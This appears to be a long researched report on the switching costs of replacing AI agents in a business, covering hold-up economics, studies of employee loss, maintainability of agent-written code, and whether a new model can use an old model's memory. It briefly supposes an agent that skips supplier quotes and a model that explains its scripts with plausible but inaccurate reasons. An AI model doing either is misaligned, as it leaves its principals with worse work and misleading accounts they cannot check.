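### General Motors and Fisher Body

General Motors' dealings with Fisher Body are the most famous example of hold-up, though they may not have been one. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all of its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. This made it safe for Fisher to invest in new capacity, but General Motors then needed protection from high prices, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, and no higher than what Fisher charged other customers for similar bodies. In the 1978 account by Klein and colleagues, demand for closed bodies then rose sharply, Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, and by 1924 General Motors found the arrangement intolerable. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher's shares in 1926.

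Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found from records that the body plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 were near General Motors' plants. Fred Fisher had joined General Motors' executive committee in 1922, and his brother Lawrence became head of Cadillac in 1925. General Motors would have been unlikely to appoint them if they were cheating the company. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, also found that the relationship was based on trust.

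Benjamin Klein now accepts that the plants were in the right places, but he still believes that a hold-up occurred. Klein (2007), in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, argues that Fisher got General Motors to pay for half of the investment in new plants, contrary to their original understanding. The price formula still included a margin to reward Fisher for its capital, so Fisher earned more on less capital. Coase, however, sees this kind of payment as ordinary business, because American businessmen he interviewed in 1931 and 1932 told him that customers normally paid for equipment dedicated to their own use.

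Coase's evidence refutes the original story, and Klein's revised version depends on what the parties understood in 1919, which is hard to establish. They agree more closely about a later dispute. In 1925 General Motors wanted a new body plant in Flint, but the Fishers preferred to expand in Detroit. Klein says the delay was wasteful, while Coase points out that Detroit was cheaper for serving Fisher's other customers. A customer whose AI provider asks it to share the cost of a new integration might find it just as hard to tell whether the request is fair.

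The purchase did not make the Fisher brothers replaceable either. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, found that General Motors first invested in their company mainly to gain access to their skills, and later bought the rest partly because it feared they would leave. *The holdup game* (2020) reports that in 1934, eight years after the purchase, the brothers, who still ran the factories, threatened to leave together, and William du Pont called the threat "almost a hold up".

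### Coal contracts

Broader evidence supports the theory better than this case does. *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (Joskow, 1987) examines contracts between American coal suppliers and electricity companies. A power station built beside a mine depends heavily on that mine, and the mine depends on the power station. Joskow found that when such investments mattered more, buyers and sellers signed longer contracts instead of relying on repeated bargaining. Klein quotes the economist Michael Whinston, who called the evidence that specific investments lead firms to integrate "one of the great success stories" of the field.

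These findings show that firms act as if they want to avoid hold-up, but not how often hold-up happens or how much it costs. Successful precautions would make it rare. A. O. Smith, which made car frames with equipment largely specific to General Motors, remained an independent supplier on good terms with GM for decades.

Long contracts suit coal better than AI. A power station will want much the same coal in fifteen years, but a distributor that commits to one agent for that long may miss far better ones. The distributor might do better with a two-year contract and a clause like Fisher's that stops the provider from charging it more than other customers pay for the same service. If the provider is still competing for new customers, that competition would then protect existing customers too.

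### Low opening prices

Customers may receive some of the provider's later gains in advance. Suppose several providers want the distributor's business, and each expects to collect an extra $100,000 from it once leaving would cost the distributor $200,000. Competition could force them to offer up to $100,000 in free setup and early discounts. If they offered the full amount, the distributor would pay about the same in total as if switching were free, but moving to a better agent later would still be expensive.

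Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can sometimes work this well, but they think switching costs more often weaken competition. A seller that has many captive customers and must charge everyone the same price may keep that price high rather than cut it to attract new ones. The equal-price clause could therefore make a provider with many dependent customers less willing to offer discounts.

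An opening discount is also unlikely to compensate the distributor for the agent's later conduct. A provider can estimate how much it will gain from higher fees later and return some of that gain at the start. But if the provider doesn't benefit when the agent skips quotes, it has no gain from that conduct to share.

### Second sourcing

A provider might promise not to exploit its customers and rely on its reputation to make the promise believable. Klein and colleagues argue that this works as long as the future business the provider would lose by breaking the promise is worth more than the immediate gain. They worry about a franchisor whose chain has finished growing, because it no longer needs to attract new franchisees. By the same logic, customers should trust an AI provider's reputation most while the provider is growing quickly, and less once most of its likely customers have signed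 up.

*Second sourcing*, in which a seller enables another company to supply the same product, is a stronger commitment. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) showed that a monopolist can gain by inviting competition. Customers who must pay to set up a product will hesitate if they expect the seller to raise its price afterwards, but they will invest if they expect a competitor to keep the price down. *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) argued that competition between licensed suppliers can also assure buyers that quality will not deteriorate when a contract cannot specify it.

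An AI provider would have most reason to offer a second source when it is new and customers are refusing to build around its agent. If those customers would otherwise stay away, the provider could never have overcharged them, so it gains their ordinary fees and gives up nothing it would have collected. An established provider has less reason, because many of its customers would sign up anyway and it would lose the chance to charge them more. Large customers may still get a second source by refusing to buy without one.

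The second supplier must also be independent. If two cloud companies serve the same model, but its developer sets the price and can withdraw the model from both, the distributor is protected against little more than an outage. Releasing a model's weights under a permanent licence is a firmer commitment because other companies can keep serving that version whatever the developer does later. However, the developer can still keep the next version to itself.

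Getting the same model from a second supplier would not change how it behaves. To stop the skipped quotes by switching, the distributor needs a different model that can work from the same notes.

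## What does it cost an employer to lose a long-tenured employee?

When a skilled employee dies suddenly, a small firm loses the equivalent of eight months to three years of that person's pay, according to the most thorough estimate. Employers with notice of a departure can lose much less, and a few people cost far more than average to replace. The distributor's $80,000 switching cost is invented, but economists have studied the loss of employees across thousands of real firms.

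### Skills that are worth more in one firm

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker divided what people learn at work into general skills, which raise their output anywhere, and *firm-specific human capital*, which raises it only or mainly at their present employer. For a buyer at the distributor, reading a balance sheet is a general skill, while knowing which of the company's warehouses can take a late pallet is a specific one. Becker expected the employer and the worker to share both the cost of specific training and the return from it. If the worker paid for all of it, the firm could later refuse to reward a skill that nobody else wants, and if the firm paid for all of it, the worker could quit and the firm would lose its money. This is the same hold-up problem as in the printing press example, except that the investment is in a person's skills.

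Edward Lazear proposed a different version in 2009, in which every skill is general but firms need skills in different proportions. Suppose the distributor's buying is 30 percent negotiation and 70 percent customs paperwork, while at most firms the split is 80 to 20. The distributor's long-serving buyer rates 4 at negotiation and 10 at paperwork, and a typical outside candidate rates 10 at negotiation and 4 at paperwork.

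| | Value to the distributor | Value to most other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Long-serving buyer | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 |
| Outside candidate | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 |

The buyer is hard to replace even though he knows no secrets and most employers would prefer the candidate. In a port city full of importers, the distributor could probably find someone else with his mix of skills. Under Lazear's version, the same employee should therefore be harder to replace where few other people do similar work.

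Pay usually rises with years of service, but the rise can overstate or understate the value of specific skill. People who happen to find well-paid jobs that suit them would stay while others moved on, so a survey would find that long-serving staff earned more even if nobody's pay ever rose with service. Employers may also hold back pay until later in a career to discourage people from leaving or slacking. Both effects would make specific skill look more valuable than it is. But rivals won't bid for a skill they can't use, so the employer may keep most of the skill's value, and pay would then understate it.

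### Deaths in small German firms

Ordinary departures are also poor evidence, because many happen when a firm is doing badly. Economists therefore again study sudden deaths. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to find 33,983 people who died while employed full-time at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. They excluded anyone who was 65 or over or had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, so most of the remaining deaths were probably unexpected to the employer. They matched each firm with a similar one that employed a worker of the same age, sex, education level and pay bracket who did not die. On average, the workers who died were 46, had been with the firm for about nine years and earned €31,753 a year.

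For each employee who died, firms hired 0.4 more people than the matched firms did in the following year, and about 0.3 more over the next two years. They also paid the surviving full-time colleagues an average of €187 more in the first year, or about 0.7 percent of their earnings. The extra pay for all the colleagues totaled €4,241 over five years.

These raises are the main evidence that replacement is costly. If a firm could hire an equally good outsider at the going wage, a death would not change how much the survivors were worth to it. The survivors also became slightly more likely to stay. If they had demanded more money because the workplace had become sadder or seemed more dangerous, more of them should have left.

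Jäger and colleagues use a model to infer a replacement cost from the raises. In the model, a firm that is short of a worker can hire someone or spend more on keeping the people it has, and it does both until an additional worker costs the same either way. Over five years, each coworker received €534 more and stayed an average of 0.022 years longer, so by a simple calculation, keeping an experienced worker for one extra year cost about €24,300. The full model also estimates how the cost per hire rises as a firm hires more people, and its results depend heavily on the assumptions.

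| Method | Cost of replacing one worker, in annual salaries |
|---|---|
| Surveys of employers' hiring and training costs | About 0.1 |
| Extra pay per additional year that colleagues stayed | Roughly 1 |
| Full model, if colleagues may also have worked longer hours | 0.65 |
| Full model, if hours did not change | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Full model, if the firm also faces stiffer competition for customers | 4.4 |

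The surveys probably leave out the months in which a new employee works slowly and the chance that the employee turns out to be unsuitable. The figure of 4.4 salaries is hard to believe because it requires the going wage for new employees to be minus €63,000 a year.

Whether 0.65 is better than the higher figures depends partly on overtime. If the survivors earned more because they worked longer, some of the extra pay was for the additional work rather than for staying. Jäger and colleagues found no significant change in hours, but their data on hours cover only a few years and may miss overtime. In Denmark, however, Bertheau's *Identifying Core Parameters of Labor Market Models* found that unexpected deaths raised colleagues' hours as well as their earnings, while the firm's output fell temporarily. This favours the lower end of the range, which is about eight months' pay, or about $33,000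 for a buyer who earns $50,000 a year.

In the model, pay can also understate the cost of losing an experienced worker. The worker's premium over the going wage equals the cost of hiring one more person multiplied by η / (1 + η), where η measures how strongly retention responds to the premium. Jäger and colleagues estimate η at between 0.3 and 0.4, so the premium is about a quarter of the replacement cost. Someone who would cost €40,000 to replace would earn only about €10,000 a year more than a newcomer.

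Length of service seems to matter. Averaged over five years, colleagues' pay rose by a statistically detectable amount only when the person who died had served for more than ten years. But the estimates for the other groups are too imprecise to rule out similar effects, so this does not prove that long-serving employees cost more to lose.

Departures can be much cheaper when the employer has time to prepare. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *How Costly Is Turnover?*, followed the daily sales of small retail teams whose members had to give advance notice. They counted the costs of being short-staffed, training a newcomer, the time colleagues spent recruiting, and the fall in morale after someone announced a departure. Even with all of these included, a 10 percent increase in turnover cost the employer only about as much as a 0.6 percent increase in wages. Kuhn and Yu attribute this low cost to the employer's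 personnel policies. Selling in a shop may also be quicker to learn than many of the jobs in the German sample, so notice probably explains only part of the difference.

### What the firm forgets

The German studies estimate the cost of losing a worker but do not show which knowledge was lost. To investigate that, Akerman and Holzheu (2026), in *Lost Knowledge and New Products*, used 2,027 sudden deaths among workers at Swedish manufacturers, from causes such as strokes and traffic accidents. They used career records to count each worker's years at earlier employers that made a particular product. Six years at a maker of glass bottles, for example, counted as six years' experience with bottles. They then compared products within the same firm to see whether those the worker had experience with did worse after the death.

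Those products did worse. In an ordinary year, a firm had about a 2.5 percent chance of starting to make a new product that the worker knew. Losing someone with the average experience of just over five years reduced that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or more than a quarter. Akerman and Holzheu calculate that if a new product is worth $10 million to the firm, the expected loss is about $70,000 per worker. A firm could therefore justify spending up to that amount to record what the worker knows or teach it to someone else.

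Sales of the products that the worker knew also fell, and about 92 percent of that loss rose in proportion to the worker's experience from earlier jobs. This fits poorly with the theory of firm-specific human capital, because another recruit could in principle bring the same knowledge if it was learned elsewhere. Losses were larger for university-educated workers, but only 62 percent was tied to earlier experience, so their value may have depended more on the particular firm.

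But comparing one product with another cannot detect a loss that affects every product equally. If the dead worker was the only person who could get a rushed order approved, all the firm's products would suffer together. Much firm-specific knowledge is probably of this kind. Akerman and Holzheu acknowledge that the estimated portable share may be an upper bound. They also find that output per worker across the whole firm fell by about 3 percent in the year after a death.

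The losses were smaller for core products, those in the firm's main product category, where each lost year of experience reduced sales growth by about a third as much as it did across all products. Akerman and Holzheu think this is because routines, documents and other staff already hold much of the knowledge about core products. If the same is true of the catering distributor, losing its purchasing agent would disrupt orders for imported glassware that only the agent has ever bought more than orders for paper cups, which half the warehouse staff understand.

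### Skill that depends on the workplace

Many American heart surgeons operate at several hospitals during the same period. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) compared each surgeon's results across hospitals. A surgeon's patients at a given hospital were less likely to die if he had recently performed more operations there, but his operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Since practice anywhere should improve his manual skill equally, Huckman and Pisano suggest that he benefits from getting to know a particular hospital and its resources.

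*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that star stock analysts at investment banks did worse as soon as they changed employers, and that the decline lasted at least five years. Analysts who brought their teammates with them, or who moved to a bank with better resources, showed no significant decline. Part of what looked like individual talent had apparently come from the old employer. For AI agents, this is a reason to test a model together with the harness, notes and scripts it will use, because a model that performs very well in one setting may be ordinary in another.

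An experienced employee's departure can also hurt the colleagues who remain. Bartel, Beaulieu, Phibbs and Stone (2014), in *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, studied nursing units in a large hospital system. When an experienced nurse left, the unit's results worsened by more than the fall in its average experience would explain. The unit therefore also loses some of its members' ability to work together, which hiring an equally experienced nurse from elsewhere would not immediately restore.

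Research on scientists and inventors shows the same kind of loss. According to Akerman and Holzheu, Azoulay and co-authors found that collaborators published about 5 to 8 percent less after the death of a "superstar" scientist, and Jaravel and co-authors found that an inventor's death reduced follow-on innovation by collaborators by about 10 percent. But many of a scientist's collaborators work at other institutions, so these figures do not measure what the employer lost. They are better evidence that knowledge can belong to a working relationship, and that interviewing one of the partners cannot preserve it.

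### The people who are hardest to replace

The average cost of losing an employee can be modest even when losing one particular person would cripple the firm. Suppose a firm has twenty employees, and losing any of nineteen would cost half that person's annual salary, while losing the twentieth would cost ten salaries. The average is just under one salary, which is within the German estimates, but no single departure would cost that amount. The range from 0.65 to 2.8 salaries reflects uncertainty about the average, not differences between employees, so it doesn't account for such outliers.

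The studies give some idea of who the twentieth employee might be. Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacement costs are about twice as high where relatively few people nearby work in the same occupation, as Lazear's theory predicts, although the underlying differences in pay were not statistically significant. They also found that when a manager died, the pay of colleagues in other occupations tended to fall, apparently because those colleagues were less useful without the manager. The death of an ordinary worker, by contrast, made the remaining staff more valuable.

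Seniority alone does not make someone hard to replace. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, studied what happened to 12,753 Danish firms when their chief executives went into hospital. After a stay of five to seven days, profitability fell by 7 percent in the year of the illness, according to a summary by the business school INSEAD (2020). The effects were larger at growing firms, at family-controlled firms and in industries that rely heavily on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives did not have similar effects, perhaps because colleagues could cover for them.

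These losses occurred while chief executives were temporarily absent, so they don't show what a firm would lose by replacing one permanently. Some firms' share prices rose after an executive's sudden death, which suggests that a successor might even do better.

A software project's *truck factor* is a rough measure of how much it depends on a few people. It is the smallest number of developers who would have to disappear, for instance by being hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble. Researchers usually estimate it by working out from the project's history who knows each file, then removing the most knowledgeable developers one by one until more than half the files have nobody left who knows them. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino et al., 2016) applied this method to 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that about two-thirds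 had a truck factor of one or two.

Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019) and found that 315 had at some point lost every developer counted in the truck factor. Of these, 128 (41 percent) survived because new developers took over. The newcomers stepped in mainly because they used the software themselves. They said their biggest obstacles were a lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code.

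The other 59 percent doesn't predict what would happen in businesses, because volunteers may abandon a project when users have already moved to something better, and a company can pay someone to learn unfamiliar code. But the distributor would face similar obstacles. Its purchasing agent wrote forty scripts that no employee has read closely, so their truck factor is one if the agent counts as a developer. Anyone who took over would need the authority to change the scripts and time to understand them.

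Across these studies, the employees who are hardest to replace seem to be those whose knowledge few colleagues share and few outsiders could supply. An employer can check whether colleagues share it by asking who else could do each person's work at short notice. Checking whether outsiders have it is harder without advertising the job.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI agents

The studies of deaths probably overstate the cost of a planned change of agent. A dead buyer cannot explain what he meant by "usual check on pallets", and one who has resigned may answer questions for two weeks at most. The purchasing agent can keep placing orders while its successor learns, and the distributor can ask it about every script and every line of its notes. A second copy can answer these questions while the first keeps working. Morale will not drop when the distributor announces the change. In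 these respects, replacing an agent is more like the departures that Kuhn and Yu studied, with as long a notice period as the distributor wants.

Questioning the agent helps only if its answers are accurate. An employee may honestly misdescribe how he makes decisions, and a model may explain a script with a plausible reason that wasn't its actual reason for writing it. The distributor can test the explanations by giving them to the successor with a set of old orders and checking whether they help it reproduce the incumbent's good decisions.

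A *model retirement*, when a provider stops serving a model version and requests to it start to fail, is riskier than the comparison suggests. It removes every copy of that version at once. Akerman and Holzheu advise firms to spread knowledge among several workers, which makes sense because two workers rarely die in the same week. But a hundred copies of one model would still have a truck factor of one. To get the protection that a second buyer provides, the distributor would need a different model that can already do the work.

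If the distributor uses the same model for purchasing, invoicing and customer complaints, the model's retirement would also force it to replace all three agents at once. The German estimates do not measure the cost of replacing several at once, because Jäger and colleagues excluded firms in which more than one worker died in the same year. They did this to keep out disasters that might have harmed the firm in other ways.

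The agent's notes and scripts would survive the retirement if the distributor controlled them. The distributor could also run as many copies of the new model as it could afford, so it would not face the shortage of recruits that makes replacement expensive in a small town. But the German firms also relied on their remaining workers, especially those in the same occupation as the worker who died, and paid to keep them. At the distributor, the equivalent workers are the two former buyers. If they have forgotten how the purchasing works or have left the company by then, nobody will be able to tell whether the new agent is doing it properly.

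## What does a working AI agent build up that a successor would lack?

After eighteen months, the distributor's purchasing agent has built up six things that a successor would lack. Most are files, which the distributor can copy if the provider gives it access. A successor may still be unable to use the copies, and the habits people have formed around the agent are not in any file.

| What has built up | Who can read it | Can the distributor export it? | What rebuilding takes |
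|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and exceptions | Anyone with access to the memory store | As text, if the provider allows it | Asking staff and suppliers, or repeating the mistakes that produced the notes |
| Instructions tuned to one model | Anyone with access to the settings | Yes, but they may not suit another model | Trials on old orders |
| Scripts and tools | Anyone who reads code | Yes, apart from functions in the old harness | Rewriting them, after working out what each one was for |
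| Connections and permissions | System administrators | The list, but not the logins | Approval from IT, finance and each supplier |
| Evaluation history | Whoever ran the tests | If the distributor kept the records | People who can judge old decisions |
| Habits of staff and suppliers | Nobody directly | No | Months of work with the successor |

### Facts, conventions and instructions

A general model's training covers a great deal of public text, but not the distributor's rule about which warehouse takes late pallets. Bakal (2026) argues in *Knowledge Activation* that this gap explains why agents that do well on public tests struggle inside companies. Open-source projects explain their conventions in files that models train on. A company's procedures, compliance rules and team customs are private, so more training on public material cannot supply them.

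Bakal describes what happens when an agent doesn't know an organization's unstated rules. It breaks one, an employee corrects it, and it then breaks another. The failed attempts and corrections fill the limited amount of text the model can handle at once, which makes its work worse. Senior staff lose the most time, because they know the rules. A successor without notes on these rules would start the cycle again.

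Bakal bases this argument on earlier research into how organizations pass on knowledge. The measurements come from Yahoo, Bakal's employer, which deployed 87 packages of written conventions for agents. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. These estimates do not measure the cost of replacing an agent.

More notes are not always better. Bakal cites Liu and co-authors, who found that giving an agent files describing a software project cut the agent's running time by 28 percent. But Gloaguen and co-authors found that such files lowered agents' success rate and raised costs by more than 20 percent. A successor might do better without some of the purchasing agent's several hundred pages.

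How long it takes to relearn a fact depends on how often it comes up. A successor would discover within a week or two that one firm quotes by the case and invoices by the pallet, but it would have to wait until a public holiday to learn which supplier delivers late before one.

Some instructions exist only to correct the old model's faults. Suppose the old model tended to round order quantities up, and someone added an instruction to round down. A new model without that fault might follow the instruction and order too little.

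### Scripts that nobody has read

People understand code less well when a model wrote it, even if they asked for it themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short program unaided, wrote another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three. Participants found 88.5 percent of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80 percent in code they had produced with the model, and 66.9 percent in code they had never seen. The distributor's staff would also be seeing the forty scripts for the first time. The programs in the experiment were only one function long.

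Agents may widen this gap because they leave the user less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they had to extend the game without the agent, their better starting code gave them little advantage. Both experiments used models well behind today's best, and newer models might write clearer code or more of it.

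Some software teams put off understanding their code as long as it works. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) calls this "comprehension debt" and quotes a developer as saying that when something breaks, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". A firm that does this comes to depend on having an agent, though not necessarily the one that wrote the code.

Good documentation would help, but none of these experiments measured how well agents document their work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) distinguishes people's lost understanding of a system from "intent debt", the loss of recorded goals and reasons. Code comments may not prevent either loss. In an exploratory analysis, Balepur and colleagues found that agent users whose code contained more comments understood it less well, although several participants praised the comments. An agent might also note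 in a comment that a script skips invoices under $20 without recording whether the finance director asked for this or the rule works around a fault in the ledger.

### Can another model maintain the code?

Models often do worse when building on their own earlier code than on code written by people. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real programs, had a model rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. The model then attempted a further task, once on its own version and once on the human original. Across four models and four collections of tasks, they usually did worse on their own version, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for reorganizing code.

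Standard measures of complexity did not explain the difference, which came partly from small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. For example, one of the distributor's scripts might treat a missing price as zero, where a human programmer would have made it stop and report the problem. Tests that included a price would not reveal this.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. It compared 1,996 pairs of tasks in which an agent built on either the developers' earlier changes or its own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own. But in two-thirds of the cases, the code they started from already failed tests from earlier tasks, sometimes because the agent had produced no valid change. Agents hardly ever repaired these faults. When the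 starting code passed every earlier test, the disadvantage disappeared.

The two studies therefore disagree about code that passes its tests. Patel and colleagues used older models, which may explain the difference, or their tests may have missed more faults. Either way, the distributor would learn more by running the scripts on awkward old invoices than by checking whether the code looks tidy.

Neither experiment tested whether a different model could maintain the forty scripts, because each model inherited only its own code. KC and Budathoki (2026) come closest to a test in *Handoff Debt*, where they interrupted an agent running the model Qwen partway through software repairs and gave the unfinished code to a successor. A successor that also ran Qwen solved 46 percent of the tasks, while successors running Gemma and Devstral solved 43 and 34 percent. These differences may reflect only how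 capable the three models are. A half-finished repair is also much simpler to take over than forty scripts that depend on one another.

People seem to manage better with such code than the comprehension experiments suggest. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers extended a stranger's code by hand, and whether the stranger had used an AI assistant made no significant difference to how long they took. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that agents do only about 17 percent of the maintenance on files they create, so people presumably do most of the rest. Those files also change less often than files written by people, perhaps because they work well or because developers avoid code they cannot follow.

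### Permissions, tests and habits

A successor should have its own logins, because if it used the old agent's, the distributor's records would no longer show which agent had done what. The distributor has to request the new logins from its own IT staff and from each supplier, which takes time but little knowledge. Permissions that the old agent earned are harder to replace. Suppose the finance director raised its spending limit from $500 to $5,000 after a year of good orders. A cautious director would start the successor at $500 again, and staff would have to approve many more orders by hand until the successor had built its own record.

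Only part of the evaluation history transfers to a successor. The distributor can test any successor on old orders, but it will also have added checks for the mistakes the old agent tended to make, and these may miss a new agent's mistakes.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* lists evaluation procedures among the sources of "software production lock-in", in which a firm depends on one model or platform for its ability to make software rather than for any finished program. The distributor would be locked in this way if it owned all forty scripts but could change them only through the agent.

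The chapter argues this point too without measuring it. It relies partly on research into cloud computing, where incompatible interfaces make it costly to change provider, and it claims only that such lock-in can arise. It does cite researchers who found 484,606 problems across 304,362 AI-written changes to public software. Most were signs of poor design rather than outright errors, and about 24 percent remained in the latest version examined. These figures suggest that agents leave work for whoever comes next, but they don't suggest that only the same agent could do it.

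The effect of habits is even less certain, because the case for it rests on reasoning alone. Staff learn which of the agent's orders to double-check, and with a new agent they might check the wrong ones. Suppliers adapt too. A sales rep who notices that the agent always accepts a second quote will make the first one high. The distributor would then gain from a successor the rep could not predict.

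### Do agents leave better records than people?

An AI agent can leave its successor every message it received, every command it ran and every result, along with its code, while a departing employee may hand over a few pages of notes. The agent's knowledge might therefore be better recorded than a person's, which would make the agent cheaper to replace.

The experiment by KC and Budathoki supports this. When the successor received the full log of the interrupted work as well as the code, the median number of steps it took fell by 57 to 59 percent, whichever of the three models took over. With notes written by the first agent instead, the reduction was about 45 percent for a successor running the same model and only 20 to 33 percent for the other two. The log may thus be less tied to one model than the notes are, but it is also much longer. A successor given the log of a single interrupted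 task typically started with 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for one given notes. A log of eighteen months of purchasing would be far too long for a successor to read at once.

A log can also mislead a successor. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that switched between a weaker and a stronger model from the same provider in the middle of coding tasks. The weaker model did better when it could read the stronger one's log, but the stronger model did better when it received the weaker one's code without the log. With OpenAI's models, the stronger model solved about 80 percent of the tasks without the log and 68 percent with it. With Anthropic's, the figures were 72 and 69 percent.

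Organizations usually replace a model with a stronger one, so this second result is more relevant to them. The distributor still has reason to keep its records. The log of a failed repair contains mistakes that a better model would avoid, whereas the purchasing log contains facts about suppliers that no model could work out for itself. The distributor could give the successor those facts and keep the rest of the log to consult if something goes wrong.

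Even a complete log omits whatever happened elsewhere. If the warehouse manager agreed with a supplier by phone to relax a rule, the log might show only that the agent's orders changed the next day.

### What is hardest to rebuild

Tuned instructions are among the items most specific to one agent, since they may be worthless to another. But they are easy to redo if the distributor has old orders to test them on. Facts about suppliers are useful to any successor that can understand them, but some would take a year to relearn if the notes disappeared. Neither entrenches an agent much as long as the distributor can export the notes and the test cases.

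The unrecorded reasons behind the scripts are a bigger problem. If nobody knows why a script skips small invoices, the successor must either keep a rule nobody can justify or drop it and see what breaks. Staff habits are also specific to the old agent and slow to change, because people formed them around that agent and can replace them only by working with another.

The former buyers' fading skills may be even harder to restore. This loss does not favour the agent over its rivals, since any capable agent could do the work the buyers used to do, but it makes everything else harder to rebuild, because the buyers are the people who could explain an odd rule.

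## Can a new model use the memory an old model wrote?

A new model can usually use an old model's memory, although it often does better with memory it has built itself. In the most careful experiment so far, most of the information loss happened when a model wrote its notes, regardless of which model read them later. More than half of the distributor's original $80,000 switching cost was work lost while the successor learned, so a successor that can use the old notes makes the incumbent much cheaper to replace.

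### Writers, readers and formats

The *writer* is the model that saves experience to memory, and the *reader* is the model that later draws on it. One model does both jobs until the distributor changes models, and then the new model has to read what the old one wrote. Many systems also use an *embedder*, a smaller model that turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find the passages closest in meaning to a question. An organization can replace the embedder without changing the main model.

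Agent memory has four common formats. All of them keep the memory outside the model, unlike learning stored in the model's weights.

| Format | What the distributor would have on a supplier that delivers late | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message, order and delivery record | The history may be too long for a model to read |
| Retrieved chunks | The same text in short pieces, a few of which the software fetches for each question | The search may miss the right piece |
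| Model-written notes | "Late before public holidays, order a week early" | The writer may have left out something important |
| Fixed-schema records | Entries in set fields, such as supplier, occasion and days late | A fact with no matching field goes unrecorded |

The purchasing agent's several hundred pages are model-written notes.

### One swap, measured in both directions

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested all four formats with the same change of model. They generated 48 artificial histories and asked 160 questions about each, covering plain facts, facts that changed, contradictions, and answers that required several steps. The answers were random codes, so no model could have learned them in training and a program could mark them exactly. The two models were small versions of Llama (8 billion weights) and Qwen (7 billion weights). Each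 model wrote notes and fixed-schema records for every history, then answered questions from its own store and from the other model's.

| Format | Reader | Correct from its own memory | Correct from the other model's memory | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 |
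| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 |

No model writes the full history or the chunks, so only the model reading them matters. Llama answered 71 percent of questions correctly from the full history, and Qwen answered 91 percent. From the chunks, Llama answered about 53 percent correctly and Qwen about 56 percent.

Goyal and Ray measure a swap by its *retained performance*, which is a model's score with inherited memory divided by its score with memory it wrote itself. They first subtract from both scores what the model would get by guessing, which was almost zero in this test. Qwen retained about 72 percent of its performance with Llama's notes. Llama retained about 126 percent with Qwen's notes, so it did better with them than with its own.

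The fixed-schema records barely changed because both models filled in the same form. But Goyal and Ray designed the form from the event fields in their artificial histories, so every fact had a place in it. The distributor could easily add a field for days late, but it would probably not think to add one for recording that the supplier holds back stock because of an informal Friday call.

Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray wrote down four predictions and required each effect to exceed five percentage points. Two failed. They had expected notes to lose retained performance after a swap, and to lose more than fixed-schema records did. Both estimates were about −1.5 points, slightly opposite to the prediction, because Llama's gain cancelled Qwen's loss. They argue that the average hides a serious failure in one direction, and the table supports this. But their planned test found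 no general penalty for reading another model's notes, so any citation of the 13-point loss should include the 10-point gain.

The replacement gap compares the successor with the incumbent, rather than with itself as retained performance does. If Llama were the incumbent, it would answer 37.6 percent of the questions from its own notes. Qwen would answer 33.9 percent from the same notes, so the distributor would lose about 4 points by switching to Qwen, even though Qwen does better in every other format. If Qwen could rebuild the notes from the original history as well as it writes its own, it would answer 47.2 percent, a gain of about 10 points over Llama. If Qwen were the incumbent, Llama would do as well with Qwen's notes as Qwen did. The gap is therefore small in both directions, but inherited notes can hide most of the benefit of a better successor.

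### What the notes left out

To find the source of the errors, Goyal and Ray first gave the reader the exact stored items that contained the answer, then the original event. Readers working from notes got 58 percent of the questions wrong. Faults in writing the notes accounted for about 47 of those 58 points, and searching the notes for about 4. With chunks, the text was intact and the search caused most of the errors.

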